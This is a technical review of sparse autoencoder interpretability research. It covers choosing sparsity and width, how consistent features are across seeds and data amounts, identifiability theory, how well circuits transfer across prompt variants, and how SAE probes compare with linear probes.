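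When all their latents were used, the two crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, 78% when measured over the start of a response. They had captured similar information overall, but the L1 penalty had distorted how that information was divided among latents. The two methods were therefore not comparable even at the same L0. The main experiments used only one middle layer and one L0, so they don't show how much the problem varies with the strength of the penalty.

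### A procedure for choosing L0 and width

No published method identifies the correct L0 and width for a language model, but the evidence supports a reasonable way to search for them.

1. Choose the task and its metric before training. A monitor needs latents that fire at the right times, while steering needs accurate decoder directions.
2. Pick two or three widths, for instance 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072, up to the largest that the budget allows.
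3. At each width, train SAEs at widely spaced L0 values, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with more than one seed. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, the relation between the sparsity coefficient and L0 is nonlinear and differs between models. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a controller that tracks a running average of L0 and adjusts the coefficient during training until it reaches the target.
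4. Plot the pairwise decoder score against L0 at each width, and discard the values below the bend where it rises steeply.
5. Choose among the remaining SAEs with the metric from step 1, and include a random baseline at each setting.
6. Repeat the sweep with closer spacing around the best value, and confirm the choice on data that played no part in the selection.

In step 5, reconstruction is better as a loose check than as a strict requirement. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs for image models. It considers only SAEs that reconstruct at least as well as one without the penalty, then picks the penalty that makes latents respond most consistently to a single concept on validation data. Choosing by a quality score and reporting results on separate test data is sensible, but if k is below the true L0, the reconstruction condition could exclude the most accurate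 dictionary.

Some signs of a bad choice are visible after training:

| Observation | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The decoder score rises steeply when L0 is slightly lower | L0 is at or near the lower limit |
| Reconstruction improves while probing gets worse | Latents are mixing features |
| Old latents shift towards newly added ones | The dictionary is too narrow |
| A general latent misses cases that have their own latents | Absorption, often from a wide dictionary |
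| A narrow peak of projections appears with a hump of strong ones | L0 is too high for some latents and too low for others |
| Many latents drop out under paraphrase | Too many activations lie close to the cutoff |

Someone using a published SAE can't rerun the whole sweep, but can calculate the decoder score for every L0 its developers released at the same width. If the score is still falling steeply at the highest available L0, even the SAE with that L0 is probably too sparse.

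## Varying the amount of training data and the random seed

To interpret a sweep over L0 or width, a researcher needs to know how much two SAEs differ when only the random seed changes. This variation adds to the scoring noise described earlier. A similar question is whether an SAE keeps the features it has already found when it is trained on more text from the same source.

### Matching two dictionaries

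Training can put the same features in any order, so latent 12 in one SAE may not correspond to latent 12 in another. Researchers therefore first pair the two SAEs' latents one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. The MCC score on synthetic data also uses one-to-one pairing, but it matches latents to the true features instead of to a second SAE's latents.

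Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each, and their decoder directions have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A3 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

A2 and A3 are both closest to B2, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 1.10, while pairing A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 gives 1.55. The algorithm therefore uses the second pairing, and the average over all three pairs is 0.83. All three latents of A have a match in B at a threshold of 0.7, but only A1 does at 0.9.

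*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) introduced the rule that several later studies use to decide whether two autoencoders share a latent. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. A latent counts as shared if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. They call the remaining latents orphans.

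A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. But 0.7 still allows large differences, because one direction then accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. The threshold usually matters more than the matching method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) replaced one-to-one matching with each latent's nearest neighbour and found almost the same set of matched latents.

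### How many features return with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier described its training runs as robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose also cite previous work in which more than 90% of latents matched between seeds on GPT-2, but note that those SAEs were narrower and used ReLU. In their own tests, wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. The low overlap for Llama therefore can't be attributed to model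 size alone, because its SAEs were also four times as wide.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with a different random seed. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it significantly better than one that falls to zero. Nine seeds are too few to say where it would level off.

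Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 seeds, which let them estimate how often each latent reappears in other runs. They call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. The table shows some of their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
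| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but had the worst reconstruction, which suggests a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off isn't strict, because JumpReLU reconstructed as well as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 and had a third as many unstable latents. As training of the main TopK SAE increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

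A shared seed can also make SAEs look more alike than they should. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. Another team had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed.

### What the unstable latents represent

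In the GPT-2 SAEs, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to detect the surface form of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off randomly chosen latents of each kind, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower frequency. Switching off the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

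However, the unstable latents together occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they spanned in one run closely approximated the subspace in another, so they were not random directions. Training with different seeds seems to produce latents that cover the same region of activation space but divide it up differently.

A synthetic test supports this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane probably isn't the whole cause. Two directions in a plane match at the 0.7 threshold if they are within about 45° of each other, so if each SAE had even a few latents spread around the plane, most would have a match. The SAEs must have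 learned very few latents for the plane, or mixed in directions from outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues say only that this mechanism can produce instability, not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

Low stability can also reveal a problem that automated interpretation misses. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the SAEs could still get high interpretation scores. This is some evidence against the earlier suggestion that such SAEs correctly describe simple features of the network's input, because SAEs trained with different seeds should then find the same features.

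### The case for consistency as a standard test

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the pessimistic conclusions some people have drawn from seed studies. They measure the MCC between the decoders of two trained SAEs, which reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M.

Song and colleagues' average cosine of 0.80 conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it seems to. The average partly counts weak matches and ignores the encoder. Song and colleagues' SAEs were also half as wide and read from a different part of the model. Each SAE's settings were chosen for the highest consistency, so 0.80 shows what is possible with tuning. 83% of their matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, but that threshold is looser than Paulo and Belrose's 0.7.

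Consistency depended strongly on how often a latent fired. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common group. Matched latents with a high cosine received similar automatic descriptions, so cosine tracks meaning to some extent.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report consistency because so much work already assumes it. Without consistency, another laboratory can't check a claim about a latent that its own SAE never finds, and researchers have to describe the latents again for every new SAE. The published version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), recommends reporting consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

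Paulo and Belrose propose treating an SAE as one useful way of dividing up activation space rather than as a unique list of features. Song and colleagues reply that a useful division is more valuable if it is stable. They accept a single run for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability. This seems reasonable, since training with a few extra seeds is a small burden compared with the harm of basing a safety case on a latent that doesn't reappear under another seed.

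It is still unsettled which SAE architecture is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs most consistent on Pythia-160M, and attributed the lower score of ReLU SAEs to their many rarely active latents. But both seed studies on GPT-2 found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs.

A consistency score can also rise because the dictionary shrinks. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents found with all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at an L0 of 40, the penalty also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 590. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents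 would behave similarly, but they did not train one to check.

### More data or more training

"More data" can mean more distinct activations, more training steps, or both, and the two have different effects. If a feature is active on a fraction p of activations, the probability that a sample of U independent activations misses it is (1 − p)^U. A feature active once in 10 million activations has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 5 million, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from 50 million. Repeating the smaller sample trains the SAE further on the features in that sample but never adds the missing one.

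In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separated the effect of the number of distinct activations from that of the total number presented, using 96 training runs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They fixed the total presented to a BatchTopK SAE and varied how many were distinct, using each one between 1 and 128 times. With 1.28 billion presentations, an SAE with about 16,000 latents came within 0.005 of its best explained variance after 20 million distinct activations. Each doubling of the width doubled the number needed, up to 160 million for about 128,000 latents. Once an SAE had enough distinct activations for its width, repeating them worked nearly as well as collecting new ones.

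A wider SAE therefore needs more training data, or it will look worse than it could be. Koriagin and colleagues trained each SAE only once and did not match latents between runs, so their plateau shows that the SAE's quality stopped improving, but not whether its features had stabilized.

### Comparing small data budgets with 500 million tokens

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched the latents. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They trained the reference SAEs on 500 million activations. For the others, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each batch of fresh activations, for totals of 5, 25 and 50 million.

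Reconstruction needed little data. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, the share of loss recovered was 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at both 25 and 50 million, and 0.987 at 500 million. The gap between 5 million and 500 million is small, though the unrecovered loss is about 60% larger at 5 million. The plateau agrees well with Koriagin and colleagues' figure for SAEs of this width.

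Other scores changed without a clear direction. One-latent probing for the same SAE went from 0.732 to 0.787, then 0.729, then 0.765 as the budget grew. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma, absorption worsened with more data.

The latents themselves converged much more slowly. The table shows the percentage of latents that each SAE shared with its 500-million reference, according to Paulo and Belrose's rule.

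| Subject model | SAE | 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

An SAE trained on 5 million activations can thus reconstruct almost as well as the reference while sharing hardly any of its latents. The match rates are low partly because of the threshold. For BatchTopK on Qwen at 5 million activations, 34% of latents matched at a threshold of 0.3, 7% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.7. On Gemma, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a counterpart for 67% of BatchTopK latents even at 5 million, so most latents had a related latent in the reference, though it pointed in a rather different direction.

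Ghosh and colleagues do not report how many latents two reference SAEs with different seeds would share, so there is no ceiling to compare these figures with. If that ceiling were 40%, an overlap of 29% would be almost three quarters of it. The small and large runs also seem to have started from the same weights. Two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes have the same latent number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely by chance among at least 16,384 latents. The overlap would probably be lower with independent starting weights.

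Ghosh and colleagues write that they used the same number of optimisation steps at every budget, so that only the data varied, but also that they used each selected activation once. With batches of 2,048, one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, while 500 million takes about 244,000, so both statements can't be true if the 5 million activations were distinct. The L0 values suggest that the number of steps was fixed. The sparsity penalty needed 5,000 steps to reach full strength, more than a single pass over 5 million activations allows, yet the ReLU SAEs with the strongest penalty had almost the same L0 at 5 million (83) as at 500 million (84). If the steps were fixed, the small runs must have reused their data, and the table shows the effect of seeing fewer distinct activations. Otherwise, it also reflects less training.

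### Random and diverse samples

Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations for their diversity, using farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This method favours unusual activations. At the smallest budget on Gemma, the selected vectors were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream, while random sampling left the average length unchanged.

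Random samples gave better reconstruction at every budget, but diverse samples gave higher automated interpretation scores in 79% of comparisons. Some of that advantage may come from sparsity, because SAEs with a lower L0 scored higher in this study even with random sampling. When trained on 50 million diverse activations, the BatchTopK SAEs with a target L0 of 160 had an actual L0 of only 116. Their interpretation score was 0.811, compared with 0.778 for the random sample, but random sampling with an L0 of 80 scored 0.835. A fair comparison would adjust the SAEs trained on diverse samples until they had the same L0 on ordinary text as those trained on random samples.

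### When two runs should agree

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will find the same features as one trained on all of it. It has four conditions:

1. Both runs have the same objective, including the architecture, preprocessing and sparsity settings.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the true expected loss as the sample grows, for all possible weights at once. This is statistical consistency.
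3. Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. Every SAE that minimises the expected loss has the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and SAEs with clearly different directions have a clearly higher loss. This is identifiability.

If all four conditions hold, the difference between the two sets of directions shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. The second condition ensures that both samples give nearly the same loss function, and the third ensures that both SAEs end up near its minimum. Under the fourth, only one set of directions reaches that minimum, so both SAEs are close to it and therefore to each other. This result applies in the limit of infinite data, so researchers can't use it to determine whether 50 million activations are enough.

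More data help only with the second condition. The researcher controls the first, and the third depends on the training algorithm. The fourth depends on the objective and the data distribution, so a larger sample from the same source cannot make it hold.

For example, take two features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), that always occur together at strength 1. Every activation is then (1, 1, 0). A TopK SAE that uses two latents per input can learn the two features, or it can learn these directions instead:

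(0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71)

These also have length 1 and add up to (1, 1, 0), so both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly with two latents. Their cosines with the true features are all 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two dictionaries have no latents in common. Adding more copies of (1, 1, 0) would not change this, and only inputs in which one feature appears without the other could.

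Seed studies suggest that the third or fourth condition fails in practice. Paulo and Belrose trained both SAEs on the same data with the same objective, so sampling differences cannot explain why the latents differed. They attribute the difference to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. Gerasimov and colleagues found reproducible subspaces, which point more towards a lack of identifiability.

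A dictionary can in principle be identified even when it has more features than dimensions. Song and colleagues rely on a known theorem about sparse dictionaries, which mainly requires that no two different combinations of at most k directions give the same activation. If reconstruction is also exact and there is enough varied data, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. The theorem requires about 940,000 examples for 16 features with three active at a time, and a number of examples more than 360 digits long for 16,384 latents with 64 active. That much data is sufficient but not necessary, since Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs reached an MCC of 0.97 with the 16 true features after only 50,000 examples. The requirement of exact reconstruction is a more serious problem, because SAEs on language models never meet it.

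Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic theory that allows for imperfect reconstruction. They show that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features and the sparsity setting is right, a small SAE should recover the most common features and a larger one should add rarer ones. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. This fits the evidence that common features are the most stable. The theory assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. An extension allows for hierarchies such as dogs and poodles, but the theory still excludes cases like the pair above.

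### Repeatable errors and unrepeatable features

An SAE can learn the same wrong directions with every seed. When L0 is too low, for example, the mixed latents described earlier have a lower loss than the correct ones, so every successful run could learn the same mixed latents, and a seed test would then show perfect agreement.

Choosing L0 by stability alone could give a value far below the true one. Among the TopK SAEs on GPT-2, stability was highest at the lowest L0, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia. Song and colleagues recommend using consistency to choose k, arguing that consistency drops when k is either too low or too high. In their synthetic test, accuracy peaked at the correct k, but they measured agreement with the true features, not agreement between seeds.

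SAEs can recover the true features and still differ between seeds. In another of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. The MCC was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between seeds. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the first figure counts only the 80 best latents, while the second counts all 160. The surplus latents have no true feature of their own to learn, so what they learn can vary from seed to seed.

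A shortage of latents can also produce disagreement. Suppose a model has 100,000 equally rare features and each SAE has room for 5,000 of them. If the seed determines which features get a latent, two SAEs would share only about 5% of their latents, even if every latent in both were correct. Some of the orphans in Paulo and Belrose's study seem to fit this pattern. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well (a score of 0.87, where guessing gives about 0.5). Its closest counterpart in the other SAE fired on fragments of words.

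An orphan latent therefore needs further tests before anyone discards it. If it reappears in a wider SAE, narrower dictionaries may have lacked room for it. If its direction lies in a subspace that other seeds also find, claims about the subspace are safer than claims about the latent. And if switching the latent off changes the subject model's output in the way its description predicts, it is useful for predicting that effect even if no other run finds it.

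## Changing the data distribution

Collecting more text from the same source eventually stops helping, but text of a different kind can change what a method finds. The data can differ in several ways. Two concepts may occur together unusually often in the text used to fit a tool. Researchers may rely on a circuit for prompts unlike those used to find it, or use a probe on a new language or topic. The subject model may have learned the same behaviour from different training data. Each change causes its own kind of failure, so testing for one provides little evidence about the others.

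### Concepts that occur together

Suppose half the sentences in a dataset are positive, half are about science, and the two labels have a correlation of ρ. A classifier that detects only science will agree with the "positive" label on (1 + ρ)/2 of the sentences. That is 75% at a correlation of 0.5 and 95% at 0.9, so at 0.9 only one sentence in twenty distinguishes the two concepts. On text without the correlation, the same classifier would do no better than guessing.

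Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied this correlation on purpose in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To correlate two values, such as positive sentiment and science, they repeated sentences that had both. They then trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each.

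To compute MCC, they found the latent whose activation correlates most strongly with each concept's label, then averaged these correlations over the concepts. This differs from the decoder comparison described earlier. Probes scored well above the SAEs until the correlation in the training sentences reached 0.9. The scores of the probes, and of one SAE design that makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged, were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell.

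One method kept its score even at a correlation of 1. It trains an SAE on the difference in activations between paired sentences that differ in some concepts, so it uses information that an ordinary SAE lacks. Researchers who can build such pairs can use this method to avoid the problem. For others, a correlation of 0.5 is a useful warning level, though that figure comes from four common concepts in simple sentences.

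Steering with the best latent for a concept also changed other concepts. Mueller and colleagues had not expected this, because most latents responded to a single concept, although each concept was spread over about ten latents. They divided the change in the target concept by the total change in all values of the other concepts, and the average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across SAE types, models and correlation levels. At a ratio of 0.29, the side effects added up to about 3.4 times the intended effect, so each of the seven to nine unrelated values moved on average by roughly 40–50% as much as the target.

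Correlated training data do not seem to be the main cause. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for TopK SAEs fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma. The choice of latent may matter more. Mueller and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found that most latents that detect a concept in the input do not control it in the output, and that SAEs steer well when researchers pick latents that control the output.

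### The prompts used to find a circuit

Circuit discovery averages each connection's importance over many prompts, so it returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how much this matters. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names but keeping the rule for the right answer. For each variant, they ran edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of connections, and measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 test prompts from each related variant.

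The table shows results for one indirect-object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. The prompts used to find the circuit named two people and included both name orders. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the whole model.

| Test prompts | This circuit | Circuit found on that variant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both name orders | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Answer named first | 0.40 | 0.59 | −0.19 |
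| Answer named second | 0.76 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| Extra sentence in the middle | 0.61 | 0.56 | +0.05 |
| Passive ("was given a drink by") | 0.55 | 0.52 | +0.03 |
| Three people | 0.42 | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" as names | 0.56 | 0.83 | −0.27 |

The scores in the second column are misleading on their own. The circuit drops from 0.73 to 0.55 on passive prompts, but a circuit found on passive prompts reaches only 0.52, because these prompts are harder to account for with 5% of the connections. The circuit drops about as much on "Person X" prompts, to 0.56, but a circuit found on those prompts reaches 0.83, so the transferred circuit is missing something. Difficulty with the task cannot explain this gap, since GPT-2 answers 99.8% of the "Person X" prompts correctly.

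The reverse transfer also fails. The "Person X" circuit scores 0.60 on ordinary names, where the original circuit scores 0.73. The two circuits share 30% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same variant.

Rai and colleagues checked part of this with a slower method that ablates each connection directly. The original circuit again fell short on "Person X" prompts (0.62 against 0.90), but this time it also fell short on passive prompts (0.83 against 1.02). Whether a circuit covers the passive form therefore depends on the discovery method, while the result for "Person X" prompts held under both methods.

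In the first three rows of the table, an overall score of 0.73 masks a score of 0.40 on prompts that name the answer first. The circuit found only on prompts that name the answer second scores 0.85 on the mixed prompts, higher than the circuit found on the mixed prompts. The score of a variant's own circuit is therefore a point of comparison, not an upper limit.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across all four tasks and three models. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than resampling the test prompts could produce.

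| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 |
| Only one transfers | 86 |
| Neither transfers | 7 |

A one-way failure is hard to interpret. For example, Qwen2.5-7B read lists of eight objects in eight boxes and had to say what one box contained. On questions about the last object, the first object's circuit scored 0.27, while the last object's own circuit scored 0.93. On questions about the first object, the last object's circuit scored higher than the first object's own. One mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Some one-way failures could also be noise, because the threshold allows for variation in the test prompts but not in the discovery prompts, and circuits from two halves of one variant differ considerably.

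The seven two-way failures, which include the change from names to letters in all three models, are stronger evidence. But all nine pairs of variants of a pattern-completion task transferred both ways.

High faithfulness on a mixed set of prompts does not show that the model uses a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes task, while a circuit for the boxes task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the boxes circuit, and 2% to neither. It was two partly overlapping circuits joined together, which could not be seen from its scores. The effect is common but not universal. With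 a cruder discovery method, the same mixture produced a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

A paper that presents "the" circuit for a task has shown only that some set of connections is enough for the prompts it used. The model may use different connections when it performs the task on other prompts, and the connections found may not form one mechanism. The claim should specify the prompts, and it is much stronger if the circuit also works on a variant that wasn't used to find it.

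Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. In the seven two-way failures, 87–100% of the prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant, compared with an expected 50% for random grouping. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups were no more clearly separated than circuits from random groups. The clustering also needed the number of variants in advance. The method is a good way to identify tasks that may have two mechanisms, which a transfer test can then check.

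### The text behind an SAE

An SAE can also lack a latent for a concept because the concept was too rare in the text it was trained on, as in the earlier refusal example.

The sentence-grammar experiment gives a different result. Mueller and colleagues expected SAEs fitted to their own sentences to isolate tense, voice, sentiment and domain better than public SAEs fitted to large collections of ordinary text. The two did about equally well, except that the method trained on sentence pairs beat the public SAE on Pythia but not on Gemma. This is compatible with the earlier result because tense and sentiment are common in ordinary text, whereas a chat model's refusals are not. Special text is probably worth collecting when the concept, or the format in which it appears, is rare in the original corpus. No experiment described here varies the corpus while holding the SAE's size, sparsity and amount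 of data fixed, so it is unknown how much the corpus itself matters.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

SAE latents should help a probe when data are scarce or unreliable. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights to fit and can easily pick up accidental patterns. A probe on a few latents that correspond to real concepts is less likely to do so, and should also generalize better to unfamiliar text.

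Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They compared sparse probes like those in SAEBench, with 16 or 128 latents, against five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

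To avoid choosing methods by their test scores, they simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score and then looks at its test score once. They compared a practitioner who has only the standard methods with one who also has SAE probes.

| Condition | What varied | Effect of adding or using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse |
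| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score because validation scores are noisy, and the option with the best validation score is sometimes only lucky. For the last two rows, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

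The shifted datasets included prompts in another language and prompts with altered names. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 when they were translated into French. In a further test with the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. A language model had described the latent as "mentions of living rooms", which did not indicate that its activity depended on the language.

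Most of the drop in performance came from latents that were relevant but too narrow, and irrelevant latents in the probe were a smaller problem. When a language model ranked eight latents by their relevance to the task, keeping only the top one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task. The SAE in this test had an L0 of 114 and was chosen because descriptions of its latents were available. SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes elsewhere in the study, so this test may understate how well SAE probes can perform.

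Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They tested generalisation on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. SAE probes did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritised fundamental SAE research. Because the linear probes left little room for improvement, the task could reveal a disadvantage of SAEs but hardly an advantage.

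### A harder concept: whether a question has an answer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for single latents in Gemma 2 that detect whether a question can be answered from the information available. This concept is more abstract than a phrase or a harmful request, which can often be recognized from particular words. The researchers searched for the latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, then tested them on four other datasets.

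- IDK has passages and questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about passages.
- An equation set asks for results such as n / v, where the prompt may or may not define both variables.
- A celebrity set asks for the age of someone who is either famous or unknown.

On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80% accurate at layer 31, and a linear probe was about 90% accurate. On new data, neither was reliably better. Both did well on equations, and a few latents matched the probe on IDK. On the celebrity set, the probe did badly and some latents did much better. The latents did badly on BoolQ.

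The celebrity result favours SAEs, but a user could not easily benefit from it. Someone with only SQuAD data would not know which of the top latents to trust, and choosing the one that does best on the new data amounts to training on the test set. At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but these were not the latents found by searching on SQuAD. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

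The choice of training set mattered as much as the choice of method. Switching the training set to BoolQ made results considerably worse. The suspected cause is that BoolQ's unanswerable examples were made by pairing a question with the passage from a similar question. This produces only one kind of unanswerable question, so a probe can learn to detect the mismatch instead of unanswerability in general.

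### Results that favour SAEs

Some studies report gains for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues discuss one that gave its SAE probe each latent's maximum over all tokens of a prompt. Its baseline took the same maximum for each dimension of the raw activations, which they found works poorly. On their own datasets, weak baselines also made SAE probes look better. When SAE probes and baselines both read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens and the baselines still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use all tokens, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

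The better case for SAEs is that, unlike probes, they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. In one example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a single latent separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. This led the team to notice that the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, a flaw that would have spoiled any classifier trained on the data.

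The other example is CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that fired on ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, but 25% of the labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, the latent matched the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels were right.

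Logistic regression could have revealed both problems. The human-or-AI classifier also responded most strongly to punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The SAE was more convenient because its latents already had descriptions, and it gave a breakdown into several parts, where a probe gives a single direction. This helps with exploration, but it does not show that an SAE finds things that simpler methods cannot. Showing that would take a comparison in which both start without knowing what to look for.

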